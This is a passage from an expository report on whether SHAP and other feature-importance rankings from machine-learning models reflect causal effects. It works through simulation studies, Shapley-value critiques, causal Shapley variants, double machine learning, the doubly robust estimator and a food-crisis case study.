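Wang and colleagues reviewed the use of SHAP in business research and also tested how often SHAP rankings match the truth. They simulated 81 datasets, each with 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. There was one dataset for each combination of the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1), the number of squared terms (0, 5 or 10) and the number of interaction terms (0, 5 or 10). For each dataset, they trained many kinds of model on 80% of the cases and kept the best.

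They scored the results in two ways:

- Direction alignment checks one feature at a time. The researchers raise or lower the feature by one, two or three standard deviations, leave the others alone, and see whether its SHAP value moves in the same direction as the true outcome. The score is the share of matches, so 1 is perfect.
- Strength alignment compares the order of the features by mean absolute SHAP in the trained model with their order when SHAP is applied to the true formula. It is a rank correlation, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

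Even a SHAP ranking computed from the true formula depends on how much each feature varies, so perfect strength alignment would not show which feature has the largest effect per unit. The test also favored SHAP because the data included every cause.

Both scores were high on average, but SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5 in the worst datasets. An analyst with a single real dataset cannot directly tell whether it is one of them.

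More accurate models did better, with SHAP's direction alignment rising by an average of 0.104 for each five-percentage-point increase in accuracy. But models with similar accuracy could still rank features differently. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues ranked the features in each of the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. The gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank averaged about a tenth of the length of the list, or two places in a list of 20. Some gaps were much larger. In one dataset, the same feature came first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another.

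Wang and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong as a general rule, because a noisy outcome can make accuracy low even when nothing is wrong with the model. In their own demonstration, a model of app downloads was right only about 72% of the time, which they attributed to random noise they had added. With enough data, a model could learn each feature's average effect well and still predict individual cases badly. The noise in the 81 datasets was small, so a low score there usually meant that the model had missed something.

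They found that correlation between features was the main property of the data that reduced alignment. When two features carry similar information, models can rely on either one and predict equally well. Squared and interaction terms also reduced alignment. Part of the correlation result comes from an extreme setting, a correlation of 1, where the two features are identical and no algorithm could separate their effects. But only one pair of features was correlated in each dataset, whereas most of the columns in a table of neighbourhood conditions are related.

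The Bank of England simulations by Cickovic and Serafino are closer to that situation. They generated 50,000 rows with 50 features, many of them correlated, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The median correlation between features was only about 0.2 in absolute value. They repeated this 500 times, with four kinds of model and four explanation methods, including SHAP and permutation importance. With correlated features, the median rank correlation between the estimated and true order was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, compared with almost 1 for independent features, and in some runs the rank correlation was negative. Features among the true top three often dropped far down the estimated ranking or out of the top ten.

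### Agreement as a check

An analyst working with real data doesn't know the true ranking, but can train several equally accurate models and check whether their rankings agree. Wang and colleagues measured this agreement by calculating the rank correlation between the SHAP rankings of every pair among the ten best models for each dataset, then averaging the results. Across datasets, agreement had a correlation of 0.792 with strength alignment, so rankings tended to be closer to the truth where the models agreed more.

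Agreement between the models' predictions was nearly useless for this purpose, with a correlation of 0.088. Two models can make the same predictions while one relies on poverty and the other on unemployment. Agreement between rankings was also a weaker guide to whether SHAP gave the correct direction of an effect, with a correlation of 0.326.

The check works best as a warning. If equally accurate models rank different conditions first, the published ranking is no reason to fund the condition at the top of its list. Even if the models agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. In the earlier health example, every accurate model trained without data on adversity would learn the same confounded pattern.

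### The broadband ranking

*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) shows that a ranking can be stable in one respect and not in another. Han used 65 features to predict how far broadband subscriptions in each of 83,359 US census tracts fell short of the national median. Han divided the country into five regions and trained five models, each of which left out one region for testing. The average R² was 0.533, and the same ten features ranked highest in all five models.

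That is good evidence that the list does not depend on the quirks of one region. But any two of the models shared three of their four training regions, and all five used the same algorithm and the same columns. The result therefore can't show whether the list would change if another analyst had built the table differently.

Han tested one such difference. Fourteen of the 65 features were interaction terms that Han had made by combining other features. One of them, the logarithm of median income multiplied by the share of adults with a bachelor's degree, ranked first. Han removed all 14 and trained the model again. The R² was 0.534, practically the same as before, but the top of the list changed:

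| Feature | Score with the interaction terms | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Income × education | 0.023 | none |
| Median income (logarithm) | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Share of adults who did not finish high school | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The combination of low income and low education ranks first in the first list, while income alone ranks first in the second, by a factor of three. Han explains that the interaction term had absorbed credit that would otherwise have gone to income and education separately. Its first place does not mean that it carried unique information. Han also found that the model without the interaction terms still learned to combine income with education, so the finding about the two together holds even though the ranking changes.

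Han also used the SHAP values to sort tracts into three profiles that might need different kinds of help, such as subsidies for poor urban areas and new infrastructure for rural ones. A second method, also using three groups, produced substantially different groupings. Agreement between the two methods was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Han therefore describes the profiles as exploratory.

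### Grouping features into domains

Analysts can respond to correlated features by adding up the scores of related ones and ranking whole domains, such as income or education. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups, which stops three measures of deprivation from splitting the credit between them. But the ranking then depends on how the analyst defines the groups, and Cickovic and Serafino concede that defining meaningful ones can become a research task in itself.

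In Han's list, whether income or education ranks higher depends on where an analyst files one feature. Among the 15 features with published scores, those in the income and poverty category add up to 0.030 and those in the education category to 0.018. The interaction of income and education, which scores 0.023, belongs to neither category. Income leads by 0.053 to 0.018 if the analyst files the interaction under income, and education leads by 0.041 to 0.030 if it goes under education. The features without published scores are too small to reverse either order. A broader "socioeconomic" domain would include both categories and rank first by a wide margin, but it would not help anyone choose between subsidies and training.

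Domains also differ in size. Han's business category has ten features and the education category has four, so adding up the scores favours large domains and averaging them favours small ones. The ranking can also depend on when the analyst drops the signs of the SHAP values. In the report's first SHAP example, poverty scored 3 and vacancy scored 2, for a total of 5. But in some neighbourhoods one raised the prediction while the other lowered it, so adding the two SHAP values in each neighbourhood and then averaging the sizes of the sums gives only 3. A rival domain with a score of 4 would rank below this pair under the first method and above it under the second.

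### Can SHAP credit features that don't matter?

A more basic objection would apply even if everyone used the same model and the same version of SHAP. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) argue in *Explainability is Not a Game* (*Communications of the ACM*) that SHAP can be misleading about which features matter to a prediction.

Their example is a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model uses three features: whether the student is on the honours programme, whether they come from an urban household, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts 1 activity for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for the remaining arts students, and 0 for humanities and science students.

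The model predicts 1 for every honours student, whatever their household or field. Yet if all 12 combinations of features are equally common, the SHAP values for an urban honours student in the sciences are 0 for honours status, about +0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for the field. Revealing honours status first lowers the expected prediction from 1.42 to 1. Revealing it last raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, because a science student of unknown status might be a non-honours student with a prediction of 0. Over all the orders in which the features can be revealed, the rises and falls cancel exactly.

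Marques-Silva and Huang then lowered the predictions for non-honours arts students from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2. Honours became the highest-ranked feature for the same science student, whose prediction had not changed.

The example is about one student, whereas funding arguments use averages over many cases. Across all 12 kinds of student in the first version of the model, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.22 for the field, 0.47 for honours and 0.25 for the urban household, so honours no longer looks irrelevant. The extreme pattern, in which all the features that matter get zero and all those that don't get credit, is also uncommon in the smallest models. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features and found none with this pattern. Milder problems were common, though, and one of them occurred in more than 99% of the functions.

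Defenders of SHAP can reply that it answers a different question. Marques-Silva and Huang ask which features guarantee a prediction, while SHAP divides the difference between that prediction and the average among the features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a report by the critics, rejects this reply, mainly on the evidence that earlier advocates of Shapley-based explanations had promised a contribution of 0 for any feature with no influence on a prediction. The critics have a point about the promise, since people do read the scores that way. But the scores still describe how the prediction differs from the average, and the first version of the college example misleads only a reader who takes them as a list of what decided the outcome.

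Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. The post accepts many of the criticisms, mostly as guidance for future research. This is sensible for someone looking for faults in a model, who can check each suspicion directly. A council that spends money on the top-ranked condition can't make such a check before spending it.

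The critics' more recent objections are narrower. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the rule for calculating the expected prediction when some features are unknown, rather than to Shapley's method of sharing credit, and proposes a replacement rule. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, also look for a version without the known faults. Such a change would make SHAP describe the model better, but would add nothing to the data the model learned from.

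### What intervals and averaging can fix

In 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues addressed this instability by developing confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP, which are ranges that would contain the true score in, say, 95% of repeated samples. They are useful for lists like Han's, where the scores of the features ranked tenth to fifteenth fall only from 0.0029 to 0.0026.

Such an interval is hard to calculate because averaging the sizes of a trained model's SHAP values carries the model's errors into the score and biases it. The usual formulas hold only if the model's error shrinks faster than one over the square root of the sample size, which flexible models can't achieve. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel most of this bias. They also replace the absolute value, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

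The interval estimates the score the best possible model would have, so two analysts with different good models should get compatible answers. But the method assumes that mixing the features of two cases never produces an impossible combination. Han's table breaks this assumption because it contains both median income and its logarithm, and no tract can have one tract's income and the logarithm of another's.

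Averaging over models can also reduce the noise, but Wang and colleagues give conflicting results. They report in their main text that averaging SHAP values over ten equally accurate models improved direction alignment, and in their appendix that it made alignment worse. Serious errors remained in either case.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that analysts should average the models' predictions and then compute one set of importance scores for the combined model. Averaging the scores of separate models leaves each model's errors in place, whereas averaging predictions lets some of the errors cancel before the scoring begins. For drop-column importance under squared error, they show that the main part of the error is multiplied by

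$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55% of what it would be if the analyst had averaged the scores. The gain was also clear for a Shapley-based score that divides up the reduction in error, but it was small for permutation importance. Their analysis does not cover mean absolute SHAP, the score behind most of the rankings in funding arguments.

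Paillard and colleagues tested the approach on 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, by predicting body mass index from proteins in the blood. Ten models combined had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the models separately. The combined model also gave clearer scores to two proteins linked to insulin and body fat, whose scores had been hard to tell from zero when averaged across the separate models.

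The proteins that both approaches identified include leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce. A high leptin level is therefore at least partly a result of having more fat, and a more precise score for leptin can't show how much body weight would change if a drug changed leptin levels. Greater precision doesn't remove confounding either. With more households, the confidence interval for food insecurity in the survey without adversity would narrow toward 0.72, while the score that reflects its real effect would still be 0.08.

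## Can an attribution method be made causal?

Some attributions match causal effects. In the simulated subscription business, the SHAP values for the regional economy did, unlike those for discounts, advertising and bug reports. Dillon and colleagues say this is because the economy varied independently of the other features and of customers' need for the product, which was not in the data. Customers in strong and weak economies were therefore alike on average in everything else that affected renewal, so any difference in their renewal rates came from the economy.

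An analyst can check for overlap among the recorded features. The data can't be used to test whether those features are independent of unrecorded causes, so the analyst has to judge that from knowledge of the subject. Social conditions seldom meet either requirement. A randomized experiment meets both by design because it assigns treatments by chance.

SHAP values from an experiment can have the right slope and still not rank factors by their effects, because the ranking also depends on how widely the experimenters varied each factor. If each dollar of a food voucher does the same good, a trial that gives families either nothing or 100 dollars will produce an importance score ten times that of a trial that gives them nothing or 10 dollars.

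### The back-door condition

Observational data can also give the right slope if the model contains the right features. Zhao and Hastie's *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019) uses the partial dependence plot to explain when this happens. To draw one, an analyst sets one feature to the same value in every case, leaves the others unchanged, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. If the model adds up a separate term for each feature, the curve has the same shape as the feature's marginal SHAP values.

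With $g$ for the model and $X_C$ for the other features, the plot shows $E_{X_C}[g(x, X_C)]$. Zhao and Hastie pointed out that this has the same form as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formula for calculating a causal effect from observational data:

$$E[Y \mid \text{do}(X = x)] = E_{X_C}\big[E[Y \mid X = x, X_C]\big].$$

A good predictive model approximates the inner expectation, so the two calculations coincide. Pearl's formula is valid if the other features meet the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

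- None of the other features is a consequence of the feature in question.
- Together they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a route along causal links, followed in either direction, that connects the feature to the outcome and starts with something that influences the feature.

In the earlier health example, adversity affects both food insecurity and health, which creates a back-door path between them. Including an exact measure of adversity in the model blocks this path, so the coefficient on food insecurity equals its true effect of 0.1. But the coefficient on adversity is 1.0 instead of its total effect of 1.08, because the model holds food insecurity fixed and so leaves out the effect of adversity that passes through it. The back-door criterion can therefore hold for one feature in a model and fail for another. It can hold for every feature in a ranking only if none of them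 causes another.

Zhao and Hastie applied this reasoning to the effect of air pollution on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution causes none of the other features, such as the crime rate and the share of poorer residents, and that these features might block every back-door path. In the partial dependence plots, prices hardly changed until pollution reached a fairly high level, and then dropped. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal, and said that their assumptions rested on their own judgement. The first assumption is open to doubt, because pollution would affect the share of poorer residents if people who could afford to move left areas with dirty air.

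When a feature does influence others in the model, a partial dependence plot shows only its direct effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulated parental income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' starting salaries $S$ as

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}.$$

If parental income rises from 0.5 to 1, funding rises by 1.75 and salaries rise by 1.75 − 0.75 = 1. With funding fixed, salaries fall by 0.75, so a plot of a perfect model would make higher income look harmful. Loftus and colleagues add a second curve for the total effect, which lets funding change along with income. Drawing this curve requires assuming a causal model of how the features affect one another. They also found that a flexible model can get the direct effect wrong. With funding fixed, their random forest predicted that salaries would rise with income.

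### Shapley values that follow a causal order

Other researchers have built causal assumptions into Shapley values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, changed how SHAP calculates the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)].$$

Revealing a feature now means setting it to its value and letting the features that it causes respond. In the earlier example, each unit of poverty raised housing instability by 0.7, and each unit of housing instability worsened the health score by 0.5. The trained model used only housing instability, because poverty affected the health score only through it.

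Consider a household that is one unit above average on both poverty and housing instability. Its predicted health score is 0.5 worse than average. If the analyst reveals poverty first, expected housing instability rises by 0.7 and the prediction worsens by 0.35. Revealing housing instability then adds the other 0.15. If the analyst reveals housing instability first, the prediction worsens by the full 0.5 and poverty adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives poverty an attribution of 0.175.

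*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) introduced a method that normally uses only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. Poverty then gets 0.35. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) gives credit to the arrows in a causal graph, which run from each cause to each of its direct effects, instead of to the features. Here the arrow from poverty to housing instability gets 0.35 and the arrow from housing instability to the prediction gets 0.5.

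| Method | What the analyst must supply | Credit to poverty | Credit to housing instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Causal Shapley values | A partial order of causes, and the reason that features of equal standing are correlated | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | A partial order of causes | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Shapley Flow | A complete causal graph | 0.35 | 0.50 |
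| True effect of one unit | | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Only Shapley Flow matches both effects. The other methods have to divide a total of 0.5 between the two features, but the effects add up to 0.85 because the harm poverty does by making housing unstable counts towards both. Frakt and colleagues raised the same problem with dividing the causes of health into shares that must add up to 100%. Shapley Flow avoids this problem by not producing a single list of shares, so its credits cannot be used as percentages for dividing a budget.

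The credit also depends on why poverty and housing instability are correlated. Heskes and colleagues compared four explanations that fit the same data. With the numbers from this example, the credit to poverty would be:

| Method | Poverty causes housing instability | Housing instability causes poverty | An unrecorded condition causes both | Each causes the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
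| Conditional SHAP | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.35 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

Every column uses the same model and household, and the data cannot show which column is right. An analyst will find that poverty matters if they believe it causes housing instability, but not if they believe the reverse.

Frye and colleagues showed how much ordering the features can change a real ranking. They trained a neural network on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicted marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model relied on.

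Asymmetric Shapley values can use a few known causal relationships without needing the whole causal graph. But the credit they assign can change when the analyst assumes a causal link that has no strength. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. If the analyst assumes that the first feature causally precedes the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1/2.

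None of the three methods corrects the model itself. In the version of the housing example with unrecorded floods, the model's coefficients were 1.48 on housing instability and −0.69 on poverty. Shapley Flow would give the right total for poverty, because 0.7 × 1.48 − 0.69 is about 0.35. But it would still credit housing instability with 1.48, almost three times its true effect, because the floods distorted that coefficient.

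### Causal Shapley values for COVID-19

In *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) used causal Shapley values to study why some American counties had more confirmed cases than others. They trained tree-based models on 13 features for counties in three regions, treating February to July 2020 and July 2020 to January 2021 separately.

The causal orderings were written by hand. The first began with the share of non-white residents, followed by employment and the share of older residents, then income and manual work, then a group that included poverty and health insurance, and finally population density and commuting. Another began with employment. All three main orderings put poverty after employment, income and racial composition, so some of poverty's credit could shift to those variables, but poverty could not get credit for causing them.

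The researchers cited evidence for each step, but much of it showed only association. They placed the non-white share before unemployment because areas with more non-white residents tend to have more unemployment. Discrimination by employers or a long history of low investment in those areas could produce the same pattern, but the features included neither.

In the first period, the non-white share ranked first on the East Coast under every main ordering, while density and average commuting time swapped places behind it depending on the ordering. On the West Coast, the share of people in work was among the top three under two orderings but not the third. Banerjee and colleagues shuffled the groups in their first ordering 20 times to test how sensitive the results were. The scores changed little for the three leading features but a lot for less important ones. They concluded that the method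 was less subjective than it might appear.

The test shows that the top of the list did not depend on that choice, but it cannot detect a cause missing from all 20 orderings. For example, the number of confirmed cases depends on how many people get tested, and the features did not include testing. A separate regression with only four features, chosen because they were not highly correlated, also ranked the East Coast features differently, with coefficients of 0.161 for density and 0.096 for the non-white share. In any case, the leading feature, the non-white share, is not something for a health department to change. At most, its rank can prompt a search for the conditions that exposed non-white residents to more infection.

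### Double machine learning

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one chosen factor, instead of explaining a model that was trained to predict. Dillon and colleagues demonstrated it on the advertising feature, which had no effect on renewal although its SHAP values suggested a positive one. The steps are:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the features that might confound it.
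2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and measure how the remaining variation in renewal changes with the remaining variation in advertising.

With $T$ for advertising, $Y$ for renewal and hats for the predictions, the simplest version of the last step is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (T_i - \hat T_i)(Y_i - \hat Y_i)}{\sum_i (T_i - \hat T_i)^2}.$$

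Step 1 removes the part of advertising that usage and recent upgrades explain, and step 2 does the same for renewals. The remaining variation in advertising is mostly chance differences in how much the firm spent on similar customers. If advertising worked, customers who got more advertising than expected would also renew more than expected. The estimate gave no evidence that they did (p = 0.85). If the firm had set its advertising by an exact formula based on usage and recent upgrades, no variation would have been left and the method could not have given an answer.

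Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, add that the model predicting each case must not have been trained on it. Otherwise the model may already have fitted some of the chance variation that step 3 depends on.

The choice of controls still matters. Controlling for a mediator, such as the contacts that followed sales calls, would leave only the direct effect. Dillon and colleagues advise controlling for a feature when its role is unclear, because leaving out a confounder tends to create false effects, while adding a mediator tends to hide real ones. This advice is not always safe, since adding a collider can also create a false effect, as in the earlier diabetes example.

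Double machine learning estimated that discounts had a large negative effect, when the true effect was small and positive. It controlled for all the other recorded features, but the estimate was still wrong because the data did not include customers' need for the product. Dillon and colleagues conclude that in such cases an analyst needs an experiment or some other source of chance variation, such as a rule that gives a benefit only to people below an income limit.

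### The doubly robust estimator

For a programme that people either receive or don't, a common choice is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), also called the doubly robust estimator. Researchers have used it to study food crises, as the next section describes. It combines a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the programme. For each person, the score is

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat m_1(X_i) - \hat m_0(X_i) + \frac{W_i\,(Y_i - \hat m_1(X_i))}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{(1 - W_i)(Y_i - \hat m_0(X_i))}{1 - \hat e(X_i)}.$$

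Here $W_i$ is 1 for people in the programme and 0 for others, $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without it, and $\hat e$ is the estimated probability of receiving it. The average score over everyone estimates the programme effect. The first two terms are the effect predicted by the outcome model. The other two use the model's errors to correct this estimate, giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be in their group.

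Suppose a food programme reaches mostly poor families, and the outcome is the number of days a month on which a family runs short of food:

| | Families | In the programme | Days short with it | Days short without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| Better-off | 100 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

The programme prevents two days of shortage for every family. But participants run short on 6.8 days on average and non-participants on 5.2, so a simple comparison makes the programme appear to add 1.6 days of shortage.

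"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is still correct if one of the two models is wrong. Suppose the outcome model ignores poverty and predicts 6.8 days with the programme and 5.2 without it for everyone, while the other model has the right probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average score is 1.6 + 1.2 − 4.8 = −2 for poor families and 1.6 − 4.8 + 1.2 = −2 for better-off families, which is correct for both. If instead the outcome model is right and the probabilities are wrong, the errors average zero and the estimate is still −2. If both models ignore poverty, the estimate is 1.6, the same as the simple comparison.

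The estimator still assumes no hidden confounding. Among people with the same recorded features, those who joined and those who didn't must have the same average outcomes if all of them had joined, and likewise if none had. If the data don't record poverty, neither model can adjust for it. The estimator also assumes overlap, meaning that people with any given set of features had some chance of joining and some chance of not joining. If no better-off family could join, the data would contain no evidence of the programme's effect on such families. When some probabilities of joining are close to 0 or 1, a few people can dominate the result, since a participant with a 1% probability of joining gets a weight of 100.

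A further assumption is that one person's participation does not affect other people's outcomes. Food vouchers could violate this assumption by raising prices in local shops.

### A network trained to rank by effect

Double machine learning and AIPW handle one feature at a time, and each feature needs its own list of controls, so a causal ranking of 50 features would take 50 lists. Some researchers have tried to avoid this work by inferring causal structure from the data. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* describes versions of causal Shapley values that do this.

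Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, go further. Their neural network takes a table of data and returns an estimated effect for every feature, without asking for a graph. It estimates

$$\tau_i = \frac{E[Y \mid \text{do}(X_i = +1)] - E[Y \mid \text{do}(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}.$$

This measure is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when someone moves a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Like the units that Cain and Watts criticised, it does not account for cost.

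To train the network, the researchers simulated about 1.2 million tables of 512 rows from 11 families of artificial causal worlds. Some had linear effects, some had curved ones, and some had hidden confounders. The researchers knew the true effects in each world, so they could train the network to predict them from the table alone. They then tested it on 500 new worlds of each type. This table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for worlds with five features:

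| Type of simulated world | FADO | SHAP | Double machine learning, one feature at a time | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bell-shaped noise | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Mixed feature types | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

LiNGAM is an older method that infers a causal graph by assuming linear effects and noise that isn't bell-shaped. It did best where those assumptions held. Double machine learning did no better than SHAP when the researchers applied it to each feature in turn, probably because the controls then included consequences of the feature or of the outcome. Causal Shapley values also did poorly, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.77, even though the researchers supplied the true causal model. Do-Shapley, another Shapley method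 that had the true model, reached a correlation of at least 0.94 in every family and beat FADO where there were hidden confounders.

FADO did worse on real data. In a marketing experiment, a firm sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers, which increased visits to its website by 0.22 on the standardised scale. The researchers added several decoy columns, including a noisy copy of the outcome, and did not mark which column was the e-mail. The network estimated an effect of −0.01 for the e-mail and 1.03 for the copy, whose true effect was zero. On a laboratory device with adjustable lights, it gave its highest estimate, 0.92, to a passive sensor with no effect. It estimated 0.66 for the blue light, whose true effect was 1.70.

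Across 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. But random assignment had already removed the confounding in those trials, so simply comparing averages gives the right answer. These trials are therefore an easier test than a table of neighbourhood conditions.

Flaxman and colleagues also proved that, with enough training, the network's estimates approach the truth as the data grow if only one set of effects fits the data. If several sets fit, the estimates approach an average of them, weighted by how common each was in the simulations. In the survey without adversity, for example, the data could come from a world where food insecurity worsens health by 0.9, or from one where it worsens health by 0.1 and a hidden condition accounts for the rest. When the data cannot separate the two, surveying more households would not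 help, and the answer would depend on how often the researchers had simulated hidden confounders. Based on the weights they published, about 16% of the simulated worlds had one. Hidden confounders are probably far more common in social data.

The main version of FADO handles up to 15 features, and a wider version handles up to 64. In worlds with 64 features and dense causal links, the wider version's correlation with the truth was only 0.36, compared with 0.76 when each feature had few direct causes. Pear and colleagues' 55 neighbourhood features influence one another in many ways, so they may be closer to the dense case.

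### Testing the assumptions

An analyst can check a prediction against the outcome, but ordinary data contain no true effects to check a causal estimate against because, as Rehill and Biddle point out, nobody can see the same person both with and without a programme at the same time. Each method in this section therefore relies on an assumption about causes. Causal Shapley values depend on the assumed causal ordering of the features, while double machine learning and AIPW depend on the list of confounders. FADO's users rely on the researchers' choice of simulated worlds, which is harder for a council to examine than a causal diagram.

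Sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. For an ordering or a graph, the analyst can repeat the calculation with each version that an informed critic might defend. For hidden confounding in a linear model, there is a simple formula:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{true effect} + \gamma\delta.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effect of one unit of the hidden condition on the outcome, and $\delta$ is the increase in that condition associated with each extra unit of the factor, after adjusting for the recorded features. In the survey that did not record adversity, $\gamma$ was 1.0 and $\delta$ was 0.8, so the estimated effect was 0.9 when the true effect was 0.1.

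An analyst with real data doesn't know $\gamma$ or $\delta$ but can work out how large their product would have to be to change the decision. Suppose reducing food insecurity is worth the cost only if each unit improves health by at least 0.5. An estimate of 0.9 then supports the spending as long as $\gamma\delta$ is no more than 0.4. To judge whether it is, the analyst can leave out a recorded confounder, such as unemployment, and see how far the estimate moves. If it moves by 0.3, a hidden condition only a little stronger than unemployment could reverse the decision. If the estimate hardly moves whichever recorded condition the analyst leaves out, a hidden one would have to bias it much more than any of them to reverse the decision. Assigning the factor at random makes $\delta$ zero on average, whatever the hidden condition is.

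## Do high-ranked factors turn out to be effective things to change?

Few researchers have ranked a model's features and then estimated the causal effects of those features on the same outcome. A team led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did so in 2026 for food crises. Randomised trials provide different evidence because they test whole programmes aimed at conditions associated with poor health, slow child development or violence.

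### Food crises in 80 countries

Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, assembled monthly data on districts in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024 to forecast whether a district would be in a food crisis three months later. The crisis ratings came from two monitoring systems. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification and its West African counterpart (together called IPC/CH) rate districts by consensus, while the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) relies on its own analysts' scenarios. Both use a five-phase scale that ends in famine, and phase 3 or worse counts as a crisis.

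The researchers trained a tree-based model for each system. In repeated tests on later months, the IPC/CH model scored 0.89 on a measure where random guessing would score 0.42 and perfect forecasts 1. They calculated SHAP values, rescaled them so that a typical feature scored about 1, and combined the two models' scores into a ranking of 20 features.

They estimated causal effects one feature at a time using AIPW, a doubly robust estimator. They defined a shock as a month in which a feature was at least one standard deviation worse than normal for that district. A district where food is always expensive counts as shocked only when food is unusually expensive for that district. The estimate is the rise in the probability of a crisis three months after a shock.

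Each feature had its own list of controls, which the researchers drew from a causal graph. They adjusted conflict for the weather, but they did not adjust the weather for conflict, because drought can lead to fighting and fighting can lead to hunger. The main results were:

| Rank | Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Effect of a shock, IPC/CH (percentage points) | Effect of a shock, FEWS NET (percentage points) |
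|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food price level | 2.71 | No clear effect (0.4) | No estimate possible |
| 2 | INFORM Risk Index, a national rating of disaster risk | 2.05 | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |
| 3 | Rainfall deficit | 1.63 | 1.9 | No clear effect (0.6) |
| 4 | GDP growth | 1.39 | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |
| 9 | Unusual temperature | 0.73 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 | Food price spike | 0.59 | 1.0 | No clear effect (0.3) |
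| 15 | Soil moisture deficit | 0.41 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 17 | Conflict events, ACLED database | 0.35 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 19 | Drought events | 0.24 | No clear effect (2.4) | 4.6 |
| 20 | Conflict events, UCDP database | 0.16 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The food price level ranked first, but the researchers could not detect any effect on crises three months later. The conflict counts from two databases ranked 17th and last, and both had clear effects. Only temperature, soil moisture and the two conflict counts had a clear effect under both monitoring systems, and none of them ranked higher than ninth.

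Rainfall deficit supports the ranking best, since it came third and raised the probability of a crisis by 1.9 percentage points. But this result depends on whose assessments define a crisis. The estimate based on FEWS NET's assessments was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The rank correlation between importance and effect is about −0.5 for the ten features with an estimated effect under IPC/CH and about −0.8 for the eight under FEWS NET. Correlations from so few features are imprecise, but neither one supports reading the importance ranking as a ranking of effects.

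### What the comparison could not test

Of the eight highest-ranked features, only the food price level and rainfall have a causal estimate under either system. The comparison therefore shows little about the other six.

The main obstacle was a lack of variation. The number of people displaced by conflict, which ranked seventh, is a national figure that stays the same in every district of a country for a whole year. The researchers adjusted for country, year and month, and country and year alone determine the figure. The estimated probability of a shock is therefore close to 0 or 1, and AIPW has no similar districts with and without the shock to compare. The researchers gave no estimate when at least 95% of cases had a probability below 5% or above 95%.

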